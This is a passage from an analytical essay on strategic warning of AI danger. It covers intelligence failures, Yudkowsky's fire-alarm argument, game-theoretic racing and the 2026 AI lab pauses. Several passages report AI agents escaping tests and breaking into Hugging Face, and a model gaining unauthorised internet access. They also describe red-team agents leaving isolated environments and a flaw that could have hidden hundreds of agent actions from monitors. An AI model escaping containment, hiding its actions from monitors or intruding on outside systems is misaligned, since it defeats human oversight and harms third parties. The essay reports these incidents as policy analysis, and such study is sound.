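About seven in ten alarms would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that had not crossed the limit. The scheme instead recommends responding in stages. A state could begin with a private warning or a demand for inspection, which would do little harm if the alarm was false and might produce better evidence. Responding in stages would take time, but Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough, because most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. If the interval were weeks, a state that responded in stages might act too late.

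States might also be reluctant to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither China nor the United States is likely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. This disbelief would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but also make the threat of attack less convincing. The paper adds that leaders might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they could clearly see that a rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves.

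### Inspections and talks

If states cannot learn enough by spying, they could agree to show each other more. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think the first two are technically feasible. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the chips. As smaller quantities of chips became dangerous, finding hidden ones would be the first task to become impractical.

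An agreement would therefore work better if states made it early, before many more chips had gone to unknown owners. States could still expect determined cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat inspections, because the benefits of a secret AI programme could appear so large.

China and the United States have not agreed to anything of this kind, but they have begun to talk. At the White House in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He expected the two presidents to advance a dialogue on "superintelligence" when they met in Shenzhen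 the following week, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The alert channel could be valuable after an accident. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt call could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But the caller would first have to know that an American system was responsible, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were.

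Exchanging testing methods would help less with estimating how far the other side has got. American and Chinese officials could run the same tests on a published model and find out why their scores differed. But for an unreleased model, each side would still have to rely on the other's reported results, unless the other side let foreign evaluators watch the test.

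## Acting on a warning when there is no day of attack

The optimist's last premise is that the people who receive a warning can stop the danger. States that could have protected themselves against surprise attack often did not, and Betts blamed leaders who disbelieved their intelligence services. That explanation fits the attacks of 11 September 2001 poorly. Even after allowing for hindsight, Davis concluded that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning and that officials received and believed it. In the months before the attacks, the agencies warned clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was likely and becoming more so. Studies had begun to recommend specific measures, such as tougher checks on air passengers and closer cooperation between intelligence agencies and law enforcement. The government still did not take measures that matched the danger.

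Davis reports that some observers call this "inconvenient warning". Officials accepted that the threat was real, but with less commitment than they might have had if they had reached that conclusion themselves. Acting on the warning would have cost money, inconvenienced the public, and angered interest groups and agencies attached to their routines. Davis therefore wanted policy officials to help choose the subjects of warning and to follow the trends themselves.

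An AI developer seems better placed on both counts. Its own staff produce the warning, and it can switch off the source of the danger, whereas the American government had to protect every airport. But switching off a valuable system is also inconvenient.

### Waiting for certainty

Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a meeting where American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they were no closer to agreeing. In theory, the term means evidence in the last days before a war that leaves no doubt the war is coming. Copple argues that no plan should depend on receiving such evidence.

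In 1973, Israel planned on having 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough time to call up the reserves and move them to the border. The head of military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields, because Egyptian doctrine called for starting a war with a bombing campaign. Egypt had decided to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. It had held exercises near the canal every year, so Israeli analysts were used to seeing troops there, and shortly before the attack it announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Israel began a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day the war started.

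Copple wants military planners to act on ambiguous warning, judging by how ready an adversary is to fight. But Egypt looked fairly ready every autumn. An Israeli government that mobilised each time would have paid for a call-up every year and lost credibility when the alarms proved false, as Elazar did in May 1973. Copple's advice is easiest to follow when the precaution is cheap or would be useful anyway.

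With AI, people may still be uncertain about the danger when it arrives. The bombing of Pearl Harbor settled whether Japan would attack. An AI capability that improves gradually can become dangerous without any comparable event, so someone who doubted the danger in March can still doubt it in June, when the systems are only somewhat better.

This makes it hard to start preparing in time. If a precaution takes m months and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, work has to start when systems reach this fraction of the dangerous level:

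starting level = 2^(−m/T)

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months.

| Time needed to prepare | Fraction of the dangerous level | Length of task AI can complete when work must start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 84% | 34 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 20 hours |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 5 hours |
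| 24 months | 1.6% | 38 minutes |

A developer that can add a safeguard in a month can wait until the danger is nearly obvious, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its software has to start when AI can manage only a 38-minute task, a level few hospital boards would find alarming.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence is close will wait too long. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real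 students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Each student apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no shared signal like a fire alarm.

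One reason is that people reinterpret each milestone after AI reaches it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, part of what researchers learned was that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Another is that even insiders misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose them from inventions that succeeded, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true.

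Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that people have to act without an alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his description of the alternative, which is to wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

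In the essay's comments on LessWrong, one reader observed that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it. Another proposed asking researchers beforehand what would alarm them, and a third would also have asked how much notice that event would give. A different objection was that fire alarms exist because fires are common, whereas nobody has ever seen general AI arrive.

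Capability thresholds put the first of these ideas into practice, and they had some effect in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some training in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But the company that has to follow these thresholds can also change them, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the document that contains them.

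The history of milestones mostly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs that general AI was imminent. AI has since managed all of them without causing general alarm. The article suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, could serve as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. An unreleased OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025, and the industry kept developing AI.

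The events of September 2026 fit his argument less well. He thought people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish, rather than because they fear wasting effort. But Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. Calling for caution was clearly no longer embarrassing for the head of an AI company. If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, a prolonged slowdown should have followed quickly. Four days later, ABC News noted in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice was harder. The burdens that Davis identified before 9/11 explain this difficulty better than embarrassment does.

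### Whether a limited disaster would be enough

A warning shot is an incident serious enough to make people prevent a worse one. The September 11 attacks give some reason to expect that a warning shot could work, because governments quickly adopted protections that had seemed too expensive a month earlier. The attacks also show how a disaster can distort the response. Davis notes that intelligence leaders moved many more analysts to tactical warning afterward, although he thought strategic warning was the bigger gap.

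An AI disaster would have to meet further conditions to act as a warning shot. People would have to know that AI had caused it. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, so investigators might never find out if someone used AI to design a virus. The disaster would also have to make people want restraint. After a pandemic or a large cyberattack, governments might reasonably want more powerful AI to develop vaccines or repair software. And if the damage grew slowly, through many small attacks, people might get used to it, as NASA's managers got used to damaged seals.

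The attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of how people respond to a warning. CNAS called it a warning shot, and nobody disputes that AI agents carried it out. It led OpenAI to halt some work and Anthropic to search its own records. But in his second essay on the subject, published at the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law to govern frontier developers. Because the attack did limited damage, the response to it is weak evidence of what people would do after a disaster that killed thousands.

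The response to Challenger was much stronger. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. The long halt was easier to bear because NASA had no competitor ready to fly a shuttle the following week.

### The pauses of 2026

The developers did use their power to stop several times, beginning with OpenAI. It said in August that it had paused some uses of frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and that its higher security standards had caused great cost and delay. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued.

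Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July while it reviewed its records. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and halted most other work in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

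During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

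The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was narrower, because holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model but does much less about dangers that arise while a company develops the next one.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident caused it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, until at least January. Amodei said he wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was disappointed with progress on safety. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making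 them safer.

| Action | Trigger | Length | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Review of its test records, for the evaluations | Several weeks, for the training environments | OpenAI made its own pause |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
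| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | At most 47 days until a successor | Google announced a new model |
| Anthropic's November delay | No incident | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence |

The information on rivals' releases comes from three news reports: 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The releases show that customers had alternatives, but they don't show that anyone exploited a pause, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before announcing it.

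The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and 30% in six weeks. Pauses this short can be enough to repair a security flaw, as OpenAI did in September, but probably not to solve a research problem such as detecting sandbagging.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its share price rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* mentions other possible reasons for the rise, including a stockbroker's favourable report that day. It also cites an argument that slowing down could help AI companies financially, because each new generation of models costs more to build. A company's acceptance of a delay that investors tolerate is weak evidence that it would accept one that threatened its survival.

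### Why one developer's pause is not enough

The optimist's premise is largely right for accidents inside a company, because a developer that stops a misbehaving agent removes the danger from that agent, whatever its competitors do. The premise is much weaker for dangers that depend on what AI in general can do. If five companies are about to build models that could help someone make a biological weapon and one stops, the other four companies' models could still help.

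A careful company that pauses alone also loses customers, staff and influence. Anthropic once promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped that promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The delay in November shows that Anthropic was still willing to stop sometimes. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented such measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment. Governments and rivals therefore cannot count on them.

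A simple game shows how a company that wants everyone to slow down might still race. Suppose it values the four possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that all its rivals slow down, the company should slow down when:

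3q > 2q + (1 − q)

This means q has to be more than one half. With one rival that is 80% likely to slow down, the company slows down too. If there are four such rivals and they decide independently, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the company races. It races even though it would prefer a general slowdown and each rival would probably join one.

In this version a credible agreement is enough, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the company would do better by racing no matter what the others did, so an agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it.

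Public statements suggest that at least some companies see themselves in the first situation. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He was responding partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so his essay is an example of a developer acting on strategic warning. Altman agreed with him, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he noted that his own company had delayed a model. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, also disagreed.

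Even companies willing to slow down may not be free to agree to do so, because a joint decision by competitors could count as illegal collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law would remove that doubt and bind companies that did not volunteer.

President Trump has shown no wish for such a law. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his position on 29 September, the day he published the voluntary White House accord. A serious argument for his refusal is that a slowdown confined to American companies would help China. If the American lead is about four months, a six-week delay would use up a third of it. Amodei accepts part of this argument: he rejects a complete halt because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first, and he would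 keep the controls on chip exports. He and Trump disagree about whether the American lead is large enough to give some of it up for safety.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If a company produced such a model every four months, 14 days would be about an eighth of each cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three quarters. Amodei proposed no values for the capability thresholds and left a qualified agency to set them.

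OpenAI's proposal is vaguer about enforcement. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out, and that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. UA.News adds that OpenAI did not say what role government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

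Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested for a model's intelligence, is also a poor trigger for action. It is another way of expressing a model's loss, so it is equally weak evidence of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

Critics distrust the companies' calls for restraint for opposite reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company's standards are still far too low and that its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race. Both criticisms are reasons to have someone other than the developers set the thresholds.

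Any agreement to pause would also need a way to check who had stopped training. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. If its competitors had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did and had relied on its public statements, they would have stayed paused for three weeks while it trained. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, in every frontier company, and they could report a restart on the day it happened.
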